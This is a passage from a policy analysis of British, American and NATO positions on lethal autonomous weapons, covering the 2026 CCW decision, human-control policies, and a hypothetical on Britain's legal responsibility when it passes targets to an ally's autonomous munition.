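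The UN General Assembly has given the issue broad but non-binding support. Its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports an earlier committee vote on a text that asked the CCW to finish its work with a view to future negotiations. The campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports similar support in autumn 2026.

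Britain voted against a related resolution in 2025, on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations, the resolution demanded human control and oversight until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It passed in committee by 118 votes to 9, with France, Russia and the United States also voting against. The United Kingdom had told the UN that year that it would keep human political control of its nuclear weapons "at all times", so its objection may have been to the mention of total elimination. The government seems more willing to make its own promise of human control than to accept a text written by other states.

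The government took a similar position in October 2026. In UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), an MP asked how Britain was working with others to regulate military AI. The minister, Uma Kumaran, listed UN discussions, the REAIM international summits and work with NATO, but did not mention a treaty.

### The decision of 21 November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference, which they hold about every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The CCW decides by consensus, so a few opponents were enough to block the proposal.

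On 21 November delegates instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draw up an international instrument. They left open whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the decision a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty.

Both reactions are reasonable. The group previously had to list elements of a possible instrument, and now it must write the instrument itself. But the states that blocked a binding mandate in 2026 can also block a binding text in 2028, and they can weaken it in the meantime.

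News reports differ on who resisted. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) emphasises Russia's opposition, and JURIST adds the United States, which wanted voluntary norms. The online headline of The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also names Israel. BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a very short digest of a Guardian report, reports that the UK, France and Germany also resisted being bound. A digest is weak evidence, but this would fit with Britain's earlier statements and with France and Germany having signed only a call to negotiate "an instrument".

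Russia also argued that IHL already governs these weapons. The UK's position is similar, although it has supported a written statement of what the law requires.

If members of the CCW cannot agree on a mandate, states that want binding rules could make a formal proposal under the convention itself, as Stop Killer Robots (2026) points out. They could also negotiate outside the CCW, as supporters of the mine ban did. Negotiating outside would avoid a Russian veto, but Britain would then have to choose between joining a treaty it had not wanted and staying out alongside Russia.

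The new CCW talks will also test whether Burnham's government wants its principle of human control over AI written into binding rules for weapons.

### American and NATO rules

The main American policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The wording resembles the British formula and is just as flexible. American officials have explained that people can exercise this judgement when they decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and that the directive does not require them to control it manually.

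The two policies differ more in their structure. The UK excludes a loosely defined category, while the 2023 version of the directive defines autonomous weapons much more clearly and bans none of them. Instead, senior officials must review most new ones before formal development and again before forces receive them. Weapons that defend crewed ships and bases under human supervision are exempt from this review, and the deputy defence secretary can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

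The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. The UK has published no equivalent rule for its own weapons. A loitering munition might therefore receive more formal scrutiny in the US than in the UK, even though only the UK claims to exclude a category of weapon. But the directive is an internal policy, like JSP 936, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

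NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability, the most relevant to autonomous weapons, calls for appropriate interaction between people and machines and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A munition that nobody can contact after launch fits this principle poorly, unless it can detect its own faults and disable itself.

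The principles are political commitments that allies apply through their own policies, and none requires a person to approve each strike. Allies could therefore relax human approval, as some British officials reportedly wanted to in 2026, without rewriting the principles. The British, American and NATO texts all use the word "appropriate", and each government decides what it means. This helps allies with different laws work together, but two of them can use the same word for very different arrangements.

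### A British sensor and an allied weapon

Suppose a British radar detects a vehicle, British software identifies it as a rocket launcher, and the system sends its position to an ally that does not require anyone to approve the strike. Six minutes later the ally's loitering munition arrives, searches within one kilometre of that position and attacks the first vehicle that fits its stored profile. By then a launcher travelling at 40 km an hour could be four kilometres away, and the munition may find a farm lorry instead.

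British policy requires human involvement in targeting software, so it applies to the first half of this sequence. An officer who checked the radar track before sending it would probably satisfy the requirement. If the software sent the position automatically, officials would have to argue that someone's earlier choice of settings was enough human involvement.

The policy does not clearly cover the second half, because the munition belongs to another country. The government tells other states not to deploy fully autonomous weapons, but it has published no rule against passing targets to such weapons. It could also argue that this munition is not fully autonomous, since the ally limited it to one strike in a small area.

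The draft from the CCW's GGE on LAWS describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". The British radar, the data link and the allied munition could together fit that description, in which case Britain would have supplied part of an autonomous weapon without owning one.

State responsibility depends on whether the strike was unlawful. No rule of IHL expressly requires a person to approve each attack, so if the munition destroys the launcher and harms no civilians, probably neither country is responsible for a breach. If it hits the lorry, the ally may have failed to take feasible precautions. Britain would share responsibility for the ally's breach only under the stricter rule in Article 16 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles. Britain must have known the circumstances of the wrongful act, and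 the act must be one that would also be unlawful if Britain committed it. Many lawyers think Britain must also have intended to help the wrongful act.

| What happens | Is UK policy engaged? | Is UK state responsibility engaged? |
|---|---|---|
| An officer checks the target, and the ally's munition hits it lawfully | Yes, and probably satisfied | No |
| Software sends the target unchecked, and the munition hits it lawfully | Yes, and compliance is doubtful | No |
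| The munition hits a lorry, which British staff had no reason to expect | Yes, for the British system only | Probably not |
| British staff keep sending targets after learning of repeated unlawful strikes | Yes, for the British system only | Probably, unless the law also requires intent |

Britain can also break the law through its own conduct. British staff who help to plan an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target. If they send an ally a target's position without the time of the sighting, knowing that the ally will act on it automatically, Britain could be in breach whether or not the ally also did something wrong. The Geneva Conventions also require states to "ensure respect" for IHL, which the ICRC reads as a duty to influence partners. Some governments, including that of the United States, dispute how far that duty extends.

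The situation in the second row of the table is the most likely to become routine, because the Digital Targeting Web is meant to send targets directly to allied weapons. The UK could attach conditions to its data to prevent this. For example, each message could expire after two minutes and state that a person must confirm the target before anyone attacks it. An ally could ignore the conditions, but British staff would then know and could stop sending it targets.

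The Convention on Cluster Munitions offers a possible model for a treaty rule on autonomous weapons. Its members may fight beside countries that use cluster munitions, but a member may not expressly request their use when it alone controls the choice of munition. A similar rule could let Britain share intelligence with an ally but forbid Britain from requesting an autonomous strike. Negotiators would have to make clear that the ban covers requests generated by software.

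Britain's two military AI agreements of 2026 could raise the same problem less directly. If Britain trained a model on Ukrainian data under the August agreement and shared it, and Ukraine put the model in a drone that selects its own targets, British engineers would have influenced every strike without knowing about any of them in advance. Britain would therefore be less likely to be responsible under Article 16 than in the radar case, although one fault in the model could affect thousands of attacks.

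The September partnership with the United States covers autonomy as well as AI. If the two countries built a munition together, British forces could use it only with context-appropriate human involvement, while American forces could use it under their own directive. Britain could ask for a version that cannot attack without approval, but the Americans could remove that restriction from theirs unless the partners agreed otherwise.
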